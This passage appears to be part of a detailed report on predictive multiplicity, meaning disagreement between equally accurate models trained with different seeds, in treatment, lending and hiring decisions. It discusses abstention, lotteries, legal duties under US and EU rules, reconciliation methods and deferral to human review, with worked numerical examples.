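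Averaging also loses information about how patients' outcomes are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of two credence functions that both treat two events as independent but whose average does not. Suppose one of B's two credences, 0.04 or 0.20, is right for every patient like B. Each run treats two such patients as independent. The probability that both are sick is the average of 0.04² and 0.20², or about 2.1%. For two independent patients with the averaged risk of 0.12, it would be 1.4%.

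Some see this as a flaw in averaging, because it overturns something every run agrees on. It can be useful to the hospital, because finding that one patient like B is sick makes 0.20 more likely to be the right credence for the others. A study that settled which credence was right would therefore help every such patient. At a cost of 10, the study would be far from worth doing for B alone, but it would be worth doing once the hospital had 34 patients like B.

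### Waiting is also an outcome

Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to abstaining, but a sick patient may also go without treatment. If the system gives no recommendation for B and nobody takes up the case, B gets the same care as if the hospital had decided not to treat. B's expected loss is then 1.08, compared with 0.88 for immediate treatment. A's expected loss without treatment is also 1.08, even though every run would treat A. An error rate that covers only the cases the system decides would leave out this harm, so the system could look more accurate while its patients did worse.

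Abstaining without a review is less harmful when not treating is the better choice anyway. Suppose half the runs predict 0.02 for a patient and half predict 0.14. The average is 0.08, so the hospital should not treat without more information, and abstaining also leaves the patient untreated.

Even if a review takes place, the delay may be costly. Assume that waiting costs a sick patient d, even if treatment follows. B has a one-half chance of being put in the higher-risk group, where the chance of being sick is 20%, so the expected cost of the delay is 0.10 × d. If d is 2, the delay costs 0.20, which leaves the review worth only 0.10. If d is 3, a third of the cost of never treating a sick patient, even a free review is worth nothing. Deferring A would be worse, because A will be treated whatever the reviewer finds, and the delay alone would cost A 0.24 if d is 2.

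During the review, the hospital could treat B provisionally and stop if the reviewer concludes that 0.04 is right. If a short course costs a healthy person 0.25 instead of the full 1, the expected cost for B is half of 0.96 × 0.25, or 0.12, and the review is still worth 0.18. Provisional treatment is then better than waiting when d is 2. If the treatment were irreversible, such as surgery, the hospital couldn't start it provisionally and would have to compare the cost of waiting with the cost of operating on someone who may not need it.

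## Hiring and credit screens: whether a seed-arbitrary decision should be withheld

The treatment example counted only losses, and on that basis disagreement between seeds matters only if a review can settle it. Applicant B has a different complaint. If the lender happens to use one of the 8 runs out of 20 that refuse B, B loses a loan because of something that has nothing to do with B. The complaint would stand even if this refusal were no more likely than others to be a mistake. As an argument, it runs as follows:

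1. A decision with serious consequences for someone needs a reason that bears on that person.
2. The seed of a training run is not such a reason.
3. So a decision that another, equally good seed would have reversed is unjustified.
4. A lender or employer should not issue unjustified decisions, so it should withhold this one.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan defend something close to the first premise in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* They compare automated decisions to those of a bureaucracy, which adopts rules partly to control the whims of its staff. A coach who always picks runners by the color of their sneakers is consistent, but the rule has no valid basis. People wouldn't tolerate a lender that chose borrowers this way or by flipping a coin, because doing so would disrespect them and what is at stake.

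As worded, though, the premise also rules out fair lotteries. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) notes that some schools have admitted students by lottery and that hospitals have allocated COVID-19 treatments the same way. Nothing about the winners explains why they won, but these lotteries are defensible because there is a good reason to use them. A more plausible premise would require a reason that concerns either the person or the procedure. A lender that trained only one network to save money has a reason for its procedure, but a weak one if 19 more runs would have cost little.

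### The score is still evidence

The lender can accept the second premise and deny that the seed was its reason. Suppose its model calculated a credence of 0.28 for B from B's income, debts and repayment history. The lender refused B because of that evidence, which models of this kind use to predict default fairly well. The seed only explains why the model weighted the evidence as it did, much as a loan officer's training explains why she worries more than her colleagues about short employment. Her refusal would still have a basis even if a colleague would have approved the loan.

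This is a good answer to the charge that the lender had no reason at all, but it doesn't explain why the lender refused B instead of approving, because every fact about B is the same in all 20 runs. It also depends on the lender having only one model. With 20, the lender's best estimate is their average, 0.19, which is below the threshold, so refusing B because of one run would ignore the other 19. That is a reason to approve B rather than to withhold the decision.

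Some applicants' scores vary widely between runs but average just above the threshold, for instance 0.201 against a threshold of 0.20. The lender has only a weak reason to refuse them, but its reason is equally weak for an applicant who scores 0.201 in every run. Its reason for setting the threshold at 0.20 instead of 0.21 is probably just as weak.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, observe that those who propose abstaining rarely say what happens next. If nothing happens, B still has no loan and no better reason for not having one. Abstention may also affect groups unequally, as it did men and women in the Old Adult data. The argument supports withholding a decision only if someone then makes it on better grounds.

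### Creel and Hellman on a single arbitrary decision

The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that private lenders and employers have no general duty to avoid arbitrary decisions. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), they consider what an applicant might mean by calling a decision arbitrary, and whether it would be a wrong:

| What "arbitrary" might mean | Creel and Hellman's response |
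|---|---|
| Unpredictable | An applicant may be entitled to predictability if the employer promised it or invited people to rely on its stated criteria, but there is no general right to it. |
| Not constrained by rules | An algorithm follows rules and its results are reproducible. |
| Based on rules nobody can understand | Explanations are valuable for other reasons: they help to expose prohibited factors, correct false data and show applicants what to improve. |
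| Not good for the public or the applicant | A lender may have no duty to serve either. If it has one, the wrong is breaking that duty. |
| Made for no reason, as in a lottery | A lender can have a reason for holding a lottery, such as fairness. |
| Badly suited to the decision maker's own aims | This is the most plausible meaning, but a lender doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue its own profit efficiently. |
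| Treating like cases differently | Either the lender applies its rule inconsistently, which algorithms avoid, or the rule serves the lender's aims badly. |

Creel and Hellman make the complaint about the decision maker's aims more precise. Every tool makes some mistakes, so whether a tool is arbitrary depends on how well it works over many cases, not on a mistake about one applicant. The lender can also act only on the evidence it has. The applicant must therefore be complaining that the lender chose a tool despite evidence that it was bad for the lender. Creel and Hellman find it odd to suppose that this wrongs the applicant. Racial discrimination does wrong people, but not because it is arbitrary, since it can sometimes serve an employer's aims.

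On this view, a lender that picks one of several equally accurate models does not wrong B, because the chosen model serves the lender's aims as well as the others would.

Their argument has two gaps when applied to seeds. An algorithm treats like cases alike only until the lender retrains it. If each monthly update uses a new seed, the lender may refuse B in March and approve someone with identical records in April. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan object to outcomes that depend on when someone applies, partly because such outcomes make it hard for people to plan their lives.

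The other gap concerns respect. Even if a lender has no duty to applicants to be efficient, it may still owe them some care over a decision that matters greatly to them. How much care is debatable, but averaging 20 runs of a small network is a modest demand.

### The same refusal from every lender

Creel and Hellman think arbitrariness becomes serious when many decision makers share it. If one hiring manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces, rejected applicants can apply elsewhere. But if a whole industry uses one screening product with an equally arbitrary rule, every employer rejects the same people. More than a third of Fortune 100 companies used one vendor, HireVue, when Creel and Hellman wrote, and Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 figure of over 60%. Companies that share a vendor don't always share a model, because the vendor may adapt its model for each customer.

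According to Creel and Hellman, the wrong is exclusion from a large part of an important area of life, such as work or credit. They expect many moral theories to object to this because it limits people's freedom, stunts their capacities or puts them at the bottom of a social hierarchy. Exclusion on this scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary tool cannot provide because it doesn't even serve its users' aims. Serving those aims would provide some justification, though perhaps not enough.

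Suppose B applies to ten lenders. If all ten use one shared model, B has a 40% chance that every lender refuses. If each trains its own model with its own seed, B can still expect four refusals on average, but the chance of ten refusals is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%. The table gives the probability that an applicant gets no loan from any of the ten:

| What the ten lenders use | B, whom 40% of runs refuse | Someone whom 60% of runs refuse |
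|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 40% | 60% |
| Ten models with different seeds | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| A shared majority vote of 1,000 models | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| A shared vote that abstains on both, with no review | 100% | 100% |

Methods that make one lender's decisions more stable can therefore make a whole sector's decisions more uniform. A shared majority vote helps B, but every lender that uses it will refuse the other applicant. If nobody reviews the withheld cases, a shared abstention rule is worse for B than a shared model, because B is certain to get no loan under the rule but has only a 40% risk of that under the model.

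For this reason, Creel and Hellman want to break up the uniformity instead of removing the arbitrariness. They favor a 2017 proposal by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues to keep a set of good models and draw one at random for each decision. If one model screens out Juan, a well-qualified candidate, and an equally good model screens out Alice, random draws give both a chance at every firm. A vendor could get part of this benefit by training each customer's model with a different seed.

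Using different seeds helps only people whom a fair share of runs would accept. If 99% of runs would refuse someone, there is a 90% chance that ten models trained with different seeds would all refuse them. Creel and Hellman also warn that rival firms whose models learn from the same data are likely to exclude the same people.

### Ten applicants for three posts

A lender can usually approve B without refusing someone else, but an employer with a fixed number of posts can't. Suppose ten people apply for three posts, and the employer trains 20 models that each select the best three. All 20 select Ines, 14 select Jonas, 11 select Kavya, 9 select Leo and 6 select Mina. None selects any of the other five.

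The binomial vote test needs a split of at least 15 to 5 here. It would accept Ines, reject the five people with no votes and abstain on the other four, who are competing for two posts. If the employer stops there, the posts stay empty and all four lose out. If it passes the files to a manager, the manager must choose two of the four, perhaps on grounds no better than the models had.

Jain and colleagues would hold a lottery. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness, in which a claim is a reason why a person is owed a good, such as need, merit or desert. Broome holds that a stronger claim should bring a better chance of getting the good but should not completely override weaker ones. If two patients need the same kidney and their chances of survival are 0.51 and 0.49, it is unfair to give the second patient no chance. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims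 gives both a chance.

Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery could be very unfair. If one patient had a 0.99 chance of survival and the other had a 0.01 chance, the second might still win. Jain and colleagues therefore propose partial lotteries, in which the strongest claimants receive the good outright and only people near the cut-off enter the draw.

When the strength of claims is uncertain, they suggest using the models' votes. Anyone whom every model selects gets a place, and the others who received votes enter a series of draws, with chances in proportion to their votes. Ines therefore gets the first post. In the draw for the second, Jonas has 14 chances in 40, Kavya 11, Leo 9 and Mina 6. The employer then removes the winner and draws again for the third post. The table gives each person's overall chance of a post, with the chance under two other methods for comparison:

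| | Most votes win | Partial lottery | One model with a random seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 100% | 65% | 70% |
| Kavya | 100% | 55% | 55% |
| Leo | 0% | 47% | 45% |
| Mina | 0% | 33% | 30% |

The lottery gives almost the same chances as training one model with a random seed. An employer with a single model has therefore already held a lottery without telling anyone, and it reuses the result for every later vacancy. If a vendor sells the model to other employers, they reuse the result too. This suggests that chance is less objectionable than applying a single draw everywhere.

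However, votes may be a poor measure of the strength of a candidate's claim. Mina's six votes show how often the training procedure ranks her in the top three, which may have little to do with her merit. If the models' average scores clearly favor Jonas and Kavya, and those averages predict performance better than single runs do, Jonas and Kavya have stronger claims than the lottery reflects.

Jain and colleagues measured the loss from using the lottery, based on 2003 records of unemployed people in Switzerland. The task was to assist the quarter of people most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year without help. They trained 11 models of each type on resampled data, so the models' votes reflect changes in the data and not only in the seed.

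| Model | Places in the lottery | People in the lottery | Places going to the long-term unemployed, no lottery | The same, with the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 7% | 63.1% | 62.9% |
| Random forest | 32% | 15% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 39% | 62.9% | 61.5% |

The lottery had little downside, even with decision trees, where it allocated three-quarters of the places. In Jain and colleagues' simulations with normally distributed claims and more than two decision makers, giving up about 2% of expected benefit led to a drop of more than 20% in the share of people rejected by every decision maker.

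They don't think human inconsistency can replace a deliberate lottery, because human biases often concentrate bad outcomes on marginalized groups. They also rule out lotteries in criminal justice, where each defendant is entitled to a separate judgment and isn't competing with the others. A lottery suits lending only when the lender has a limited sum to lend, because only then are applicants competing with each other.

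### What people prefer when models disagree

Lotteries are unpopular with the public. Meyer and colleagues surveyed 358 adults in the United States through Prolific, an online platform that pays research participants. Each person received a short lesson on multiplicity, took a comprehension check, and then read about one of eight uses of AI, which ranged from detecting tumors to upgrading airline seats. A preliminary study had included hiring and loans, but the main study did not.

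Participants answered four questions about the system's fairness. They then learned that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but sometimes disagreed with the first, and answered the questions again. Their average ratings didn't change detectably (p = 0.70). On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of the system's decisions fell by 0.12 points, while ratings of how appropriate it was to use the system rose by 0.13.

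Participants had much stronger views about what to do when the models disagreed. Each made eight choices between pairs of remedies, some of which had a small drawback, such as a 15-minute wait or a $5 fee. They chose a human expert 79.5% of the time when that was an option, and a random decision only 27.9% of the time. They liked training a more complex model. They generally disliked keeping the original model's answer, but preferred it to a random decision. The preference for a human was stronger when the stakes were high.

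These results show that people would probably accept deferral more readily than a lottery, but not that deferral is fairer. Participants were offered "a human expert" but weren't told how often experts err or disagree. They also weren't told that their own case was in dispute, and Meyer and colleagues expect that telling them would lower their ratings. As a compromise, the researchers suggest using an ensemble to reduce disagreement and sending a person only the cases where it remains.

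### When an official already makes the decision

A seed-arbitrary score doesn't always produce a seed-arbitrary decision. If an official reads the whole file and gives the score little weight, the lender or employer may not need a special rule about disagreement. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models to predict admission. One was trained on a single earlier admissions cycle and the other on two, so the models differed in their data and not just in the seed.

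Two models scored each applicant from 1 to 10, and their scores differed for 73.2% of applicants. The researchers chose at random which score the admissions officers saw. When the scores differed, showing officers the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is consistent with no effect.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little effect on the officers' decisions. But the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score. The experiment therefore can't rule out an effect of 1.1 points, which would improve an applicant's chances by more than a quarter.

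The university also used no cut-off score, and its officers read essays and recommendation letters. A lender that automatically refuses everyone who scores above 0.20 has no comparable protection against a score that is above the cut-off only because of the seed.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's written refusal of credit to include either the specific reasons or notice of the applicant's right to request them (quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*). The reasons must be the principal ones. The lender can't simply state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score (quoted in a BankersOnline forum thread, *reg b adverse action*).

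Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the stated reasons must accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision. They note that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its circulars on complex algorithms in 2025. The withdrawal removed guidance but did not repeal the regulation.

A lender could comply with these rules and still refuse B because of an unlucky seed, since the rules concern only the model the lender used and not the others it could have trained. If B's debts and short employment produced the credence of 0.28, a notice listing them would be accurate.

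The seed may still affect which reasons B receives, because models that differ only in their seed can rely on different features, as Black and colleagues found on German Credit. Ganesh and colleagues warn that advice based on one model may stop working after an update, so B might pay off debts and then find that the next model gives more weight to something else. Shanklin and colleagues show that, even for a single model, standard tests of an explanation's accuracy can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

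Regulation B generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. According to the CFPB's official interpretation, a lender that has enough information to decide and refuses credit can't give "incomplete application" as the reason. A lender whose models disagree about an applicant therefore can't blame missing paperwork or leave the case open indefinitely.

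Private employers have no comparable general duty to give reasons, though discrimination law applies to them. An applicant rejected because of a hiring model's seed may never learn that a model was involved.

### Automated decisions and human oversight in the European Union

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents or if other law allows it. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender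 relies heavily on it.

These rights depend on whether the decision is automated and what effects it has, not on whether models disagree. An applicant rejected in every run has the same right to a human review as one who would be approved in half of them.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to understand a system's limits and override its output, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that providers must also report performance for individuals. They rely mainly on Annex IV, which requires "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons", and on a similar phrase in Article 13.

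That reading is open to doubt. Both provisions add "or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that separate accuracy figures for men and women, or for different age groups, are enough. Article 13 also requires the information only "when appropriate". Frohnapfel and colleagues present predictive multiplicity as one possible way to comply, and acknowledge that users of a system are not currently obliged to check every individual.

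They propose that providers supply a conflict ratio for each person, the share of good models that give the less common decision. For B it would be 8 out of 20, or 0.40. In their experiments with decision trees, changing only the seed and the model settings missed many disputed cases that appeared when they also resampled the data. But they counted a model as good if its accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best model's, which was 77.6% on their employment data. A developer would have a sound reason to reject a model that was right only 68% of the time, so some of the conflict they measured isn't arbitrary.

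The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. When Frohnapfel and colleagues wrote, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, was still under negotiation. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on July 27 and postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lenders and employers therefore don't yet have to meet them.

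None of these American or European provisions mentions disagreement between equally good models or requires a company to train more than one. The AI Act leaves the choice of accuracy measures largely to technical standards, which European standards bodies were still drafting when Frohnapfel and colleagues wrote. Those standards could require companies to measure disagreement even if the Act stays the same.

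## Reconciliation: using the disagreement to correct the models

Abstention, human review and lotteries leave the models unchanged. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, argue that a developer can correct the models instead. If two models give a large group of people very different credences, they can't both be right about the group's average, and the developer can use past outcomes to find which is further off. Correcting that model makes it more accurate and usually brings it closer to the other. Roth and colleagues conclude that people who accept the same data can't end up with two models that disagree widely, are equally accurate and can't be improved.

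### Finding the model that is further off

The developer first chooses a margin, ε, and a share of people, α. Two credences count as a disagreement if they differ by more than ε, and the procedure stops when the models disagree about less than a share α of people. It uses labelled cases that neither model trained on:

1. Find the cases on which the two credences differ by more than ε. Stop if they make up less than a share α of the total.
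2. Split these cases into two groups, one where model 1 is higher and one where model 2 is higher.
3. In each group, compare each model's average credence with the share of people who had the outcome.
4. Multiply the square of each of these four gaps by the group's share of all cases, and pick the largest result.
5. Shift that model's credences for everyone in that group by the gap, rounded to a fine grid, and return to step 1.

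Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers and sets ε at 0.10. For 200 of them, model 1 gives a credence of 0.30 and model 2 gives 0.10. Of these 200, 56 (28%) defaulted. Model 1 is off by 0.02 and model 2 by 0.18, so the lender raises model 2's credence to 0.28. With a decision threshold of 0.20, the two models would have led to opposite decisions about all 200 people before the correction, and now both lead to refusal. Averaging the two models would have given 0.20, exactly on the threshold.

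Roth and colleagues measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the credence and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Before rounding, each correction lowers the model's score by the group's share of cases times the square of the shift. Here that is 0.2 × 0.18², or about 0.0065.

This also limits the number of rounds. While the models disagree about at least a share α of people, one of the two groups must contain at least α/2. The models' averages in that group differ by more than ε, so at least one of them is off by more than ε/2. The correction therefore lowers a Brier score by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)², or αε²/8, and rounding can take away at most half of that. Brier scores can't fall below zero, so if the two models start with scores B₁ and B₂,

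number of rounds ≤ 16 × (B₁ + B₂) / (αε²)

When the procedure stops, the models differ by more than ε on less than a share α of the cases.

To score a new applicant with the corrected model, the lender has to run both original models, because the correction depends on whether they disagree about that applicant and in which direction.

### Fast agreement at a wide margin

In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure 4,517 times on five datasets common in fairness research: COMPAS, Adult, German Credit, crime rates by community, and US census data with three prediction tasks. They built pairs of models that differed in type, training records or features. The two models in each pair had Brier scores within 0.05 of each other, but their predictions differed by more than 0.2 on at least 5% of cases. The researchers corrected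 the models on a fifth of the data and tested them on another fifth.

Every run finished in one to seven rounds, though the theoretical limit averaged about 2,800. Disagreement fell to zero in nearly all cases, and the typical Brier score improved on every dataset.

Zero disagreement here means no two credences differed by more than 0.2. Applicant B's credences span only 0.16, so with this margin the procedure would never count B as disputed. The lender would need a much smaller margin, and cutting it from 0.2 to 0.05 makes the limit on rounds 16 times larger.

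Behzad and colleagues also used the procedure to combine many models. They reconciled two, kept one of the results, reconciled it with a third, and continued through the whole set. The final model's Brier score was better than a majority vote's by 0.032 on average and better than a randomly chosen model's by 0.012, but worse than plain averaging's by 0.130. The comparison with voting favors reconciliation because a vote gives only 0 or 1 and the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

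Behzad and colleagues compared reconciliation with majority voting as they replaced more and more of the models with random predictors. Two or three random predictors were enough to spoil the majority vote, but the reconciled model stayed more accurate than the vote until every model was random.

They also prove that the weaker model in a pair ends up with a Brier score at most 4ε + 3α above the better one's starting score. With their settings this margin is 0.95, which is too large to be useful, since predicting 0.5 for everyone already scores 0.25. A similar result for minority groups applies only to groups that make up more than √(4ε + 3α) of the population, which is about 97% with the same settings. Their experiments are better evidence. When they gave one model random predictions for a racial minority, reconciling it with a sound model made it almost as accurate for that group as the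 sound model.

### Three corrections for a set of 25 models

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, tested a version for larger sets of models, along with two other corrections:

- **Outlier correction:** find cases whose recorded outcome contradicts what the models predict on average, and change the label. The developer can then retrain the models.
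- **Local patching:** look at the cases most similar to a new one, and shift a model's credence if most of its errors on them are in the same direction.
- **Pairwise reconciliation:** repeatedly take the pairs of models that disagree most and correct the less accurate one where they disagree.

Their pairwise method differs from Roth and colleagues' procedure in how far it moves a model. It shifts the model's average prediction to the midpoint between the observed outcome rate and the original average of all the models. If that original average were 0.20 for the lender's 200 borrowers, model 2 would rise by 0.14 instead of 0.18, to 0.24. The models would agree more, but model 2 would still understate the risk.

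They trained logistic regressions, neural networks and several kinds of tree-based model, and kept the best 25 for each of four datasets. They measured how often two models differed by more than 0.05. The table gives percentage changes compared with averaging the 25 models, over ten repetitions.

| Dataset | Local patching: disagreement | Local patching: accuracy | Pairwise: disagreement | Pairwise: accuracy | All three: disagreement | All three: accuracy |
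|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −40.0% | −0.49% | −99.7% | +0.28% | −98.8% | +0.25% |
| COMPAS | −18.9% | −1.82% | −99.8% | −0.73% | −99.0% | −0.74% |
| Census, moving home | −20.8% | −0.80% | −90.5% | +0.99% | −87.7% | +0.91% |
| Census, travel time | −21.9% | −4.19% | −96.1% | +2.58% | −95.6% | +2.42% |

Nearly all of the effect came from pairwise reconciliation, and adding the other two corrections made the result slightly less accurate on every dataset. Reconciliation may have contributed little to the gains in accuracy, because on three of the four datasets the single model that did best on the validation data was more accurate than the reconciled set. On travel time, that model beat the average by 2.61%, so weaker models among the 25 probably made the average worse.

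Haghighat and colleagues recommend the combined methods because pairwise reconciliation can't fix a bias that all the models share. They measure this bias by comparing each credence with the outcomes of the 30 most similar validation cases and averaging the absolute differences. Local patching reduced the average difference by 6% to 14%.

However, the measure favors extreme credences. If 9 of the 30 similar people had the outcome, a credence of 0.30 gives an average difference of 0.42, while a credence of 0 gives only 0.30. This may be why majority voting, which does not correct bias, scored best on all four datasets.

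Local patching also used only five similar cases, which Haghighat and colleagues concede was probably too few. If five people each have a true risk of 0.30, there is about a 17% chance that none of them will have the outcome. In that case, the patch would lower the credence for the new person to zero, even if the model had correctly given each of the five 0.30.

### A correct average can hide two different groups

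Reconcile corrects the average prediction for a group, but risks within the group may differ. Suppose the 200 disputed borrowers were really 100 people with an 8% risk of default and 100 with a 48% risk, which averages to the observed 28%. After the correction, both models give all 200 about the same credence and refuse them, although the first hundred are well below the threshold of 0.20. Model 2 had been nearly right about those hundred. Roth and colleagues state that the procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. The corrections reduce error, but they stop when the models agree.

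The correction can even lead to worse decisions. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, prove this with an example that has two types of patient in equal numbers. These values fit their proof, with treatment for anyone whose credence is above 0.50:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 1 after correction | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | all healthy |
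| Second type | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | all sick |

Model 2's prediction is higher for every patient, so all the patients form one group. Half of them are sick, which matches model 2's average prediction of 0.50. Model 1's average is 0.30, so the procedure raises each of its predictions by 0.20. Model 1's Brier score improves from 0.40 to 0.36, and the two models now agree completely. But before the correction, model 1 was wrong only about the second type, whom it left untreated. After the correction, it treats the healthy patients and leaves the sick ones untreated, so every decision is wrong.

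Du and colleagues propose ReDCal, which adds a second kind of correction, based on comparing credences with outcomes among the people for whom a model recommends each action. In the example, everyone the corrected model would treat is healthy and everyone it would leave untreated is sick, so this comparison exposes both mistakes. They report that ReDCal reduced losses from decisions in their experiments, and that the resulting models recommended the same action for almost everyone.

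### Enough outcomes to tell who is right

The disputed group itself must contain enough labelled cases. With 200 borrowers, an observed default rate of 28% has a 95% interval of about 22% to 34%, which rules out model 2's 10%. Haghighat and colleagues allowed corrections on as few as 15 cases. If 4 of 15 people default, the interval runs from about 8% to 55%, so either model could be right. Their method checks that a correction reduces the error, but it uses the same cases to calculate the correction and to check it. COMPAS, the smallest of their four datasets, is the only one on which pairwise reconciliation reduced accuracy.

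Roth and colleagues' data requirement is large for a lender, though they call it remarkably small because it doesn't depend on how complex the models are. With ε at 0.2 and α at 0.05, their formula requires over 50 million labelled cases to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at most 10% of new applicants remain in dispute. The figure is high because the formula allows for thousands of rounds. With seven rounds, the same formula gives a figure below 30,000.

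A lender with 20 models would also need fresh labelled data each time it reconciled another pair. Roth and colleagues describe a way to reuse one dataset for many corrections instead. Their method adds random noise to each comparison so that the models don't gradually fit the dataset's chance patterns. The noise makes the outcome depend on chance again, though only slightly if the dataset is large.

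### Another set of seeds may reach another answer

The order of the corrections affects the result. When Behzad and colleagues combined the same kind of model set on the Adult dataset in two different orders, the final models had squared errors of 0.155 and 0.146. On COMPAS, the average gap between the highest and lowest credence after reconciliation differed by more than 0.1 between some orders.

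Both studies found near-zero disagreement among models that the procedure had adjusted to match one another. This doesn't show that a second lender, starting with different seeds, would reach the same credences. If one lender's reconciled pair gives applicant B 0.18 and another's gives 0.22, each lender has eliminated the disagreement within its own pair, but B's loan still depends on the seed. A direct test would train and reconcile two separate sets of models and then compare their decisions.

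For models that differ only in seed, observed outcomes may also do little to show which model is more accurate. If the runs vary symmetrically around a calibrated average, then wherever run 1 predicts a higher rate than run 2, the observed rate will be about midway between the two predictions. Both runs are then about equally far off, so correcting them moves them toward their average. Averaging them directly has the same effect and needs no labels.

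*Model Agreement via Anchoring* shows that averaging two models' predictions gives a squared error D/4 lower than the mean of their individual squared errors, where D is the average squared difference between their predictions. For applicants like B, whose credences have a standard deviation of 0.043 across seeds, D is about 0.0037 and the gain about 0.0009. The developer gets this small improvement in accuracy whichever run was closer to the truth.

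The same identity shows how to train models that agree without later repair. In stacking, a developer trains k models and fits a regression that combines their predictions. If Rₖ is the expected squared error with k models, then for two stacks built independently,

expected D ≤ 4 × (Rₖ − R₂ₖ)

So if doubling a stack from 20 models to 40 would reduce the error by only 0.0001, two separate stacks of 20 have an expected D of at most 0.0004, or a typical difference of 0.02. The developer can keep doubling k until the error on held-back data stops falling. But if nearly all the available models are useless, two stacks will agree closely and both predict badly.

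### Who is left to review

Roth and colleagues discuss a man they call Kasey, one of the 1% of people on whom two models still disagree after reconciliation. They suggest that such cases are rare enough that a decision maker can send them to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is more favorable to the person. For the lender, the second option means approving anyone whom either model would approve.

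Their example assumes that the models agree to within one percentage point about the other 99%. By their formula, guaranteeing this for new applicants would take on the order of ten billion labelled cases, before including its logarithmic factors. Far fewer might be enough in practice, but the lender would have to measure how many people the models still disagree about.

It would also have to consider some cases that the procedure counts as resolved. An applicant with credences of 0.19 and 0.21 counts as settled at any margin above 0.02, yet the models still make opposite decisions. The lender could review every applicant whose reconciled credences fall on both sides of the threshold, as well as disputed groups with too few past outcomes to show which model is right.

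Applying a voting rule after reconciliation would create another problem. The binomial vote test assumes that each model is an independent draw from the training procedure, but reconciled models share corrections. If all 20 now give B about 0.19, the vote is 20 to 0, and the lender approves B with apparent certainty. To restore independence, the lender would have to train and reconcile a separate set of models for each vote, as in super ensembling.

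Roth and colleagues suggest expert review of the remaining cases but don't test it. The experiments by Behzad and colleagues and by Haghighat and colleagues stop after comparing the models and include no abstention or review. They therefore don't show whether a reviewer could decide the cases that remain after reconciliation better than the average of the models.

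## Fine-tuned language models: sending disputed cases to human review

Developers rarely train a language model from scratch for a task such as credit scoring. They start from a pretrained base, a model already trained on a very large body of text, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on labeled examples of the task. Fine-tuning the same base with different seeds produces different models, and these can disagree about a case just as the lender's 20 networks disagree about applicant B. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) proposes a score for deciding which of an ensemble's predictions a human expert should check.

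### A score based on margin and stability

The score starts with the ensemble's average credence. The distance from that average to 0.5, where the predicted label changes, is called the margin. The score then subtracts a penalty for instability. A language model represents each input internally as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Banerjee and colleagues shift these numbers slightly in random directions and record how far each model's credence moves:

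score = |average credence − 0.5| − average of |fₖ(x) − fₖ(vⱼ)|

Here fₖ(x) is model k's credence for case x, and vⱼ is one of the shifted copies of that case. The second average covers every model and every copy. The ensemble sends a case to the expert if the case's score is below a chosen cut-off.

Suppose five models have an average credence of 0.88, which gives a margin of 0.38. If small shifts move each model's credence by 0.03 on average, the score is 0.35. If they move it by 0.20, the score is 0.18. With a cut-off of 0.25, only the second case goes to the expert.

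Disagreement between seeds affects the margin only through the average. If three models give a case 0.95 and two give it 0.05, their average is 0.59, which is only 0.09 from 0.5, even though each model is far from 0.5. Five models that all give 0.59 have the same margin. The rule is therefore closer to abstaining when an ensemble has low confidence than to counting votes. A lender with a decision threshold of 0.20 would need to measure the margin from 0.20 instead of 0.5.

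### Missed errors and needless reviews

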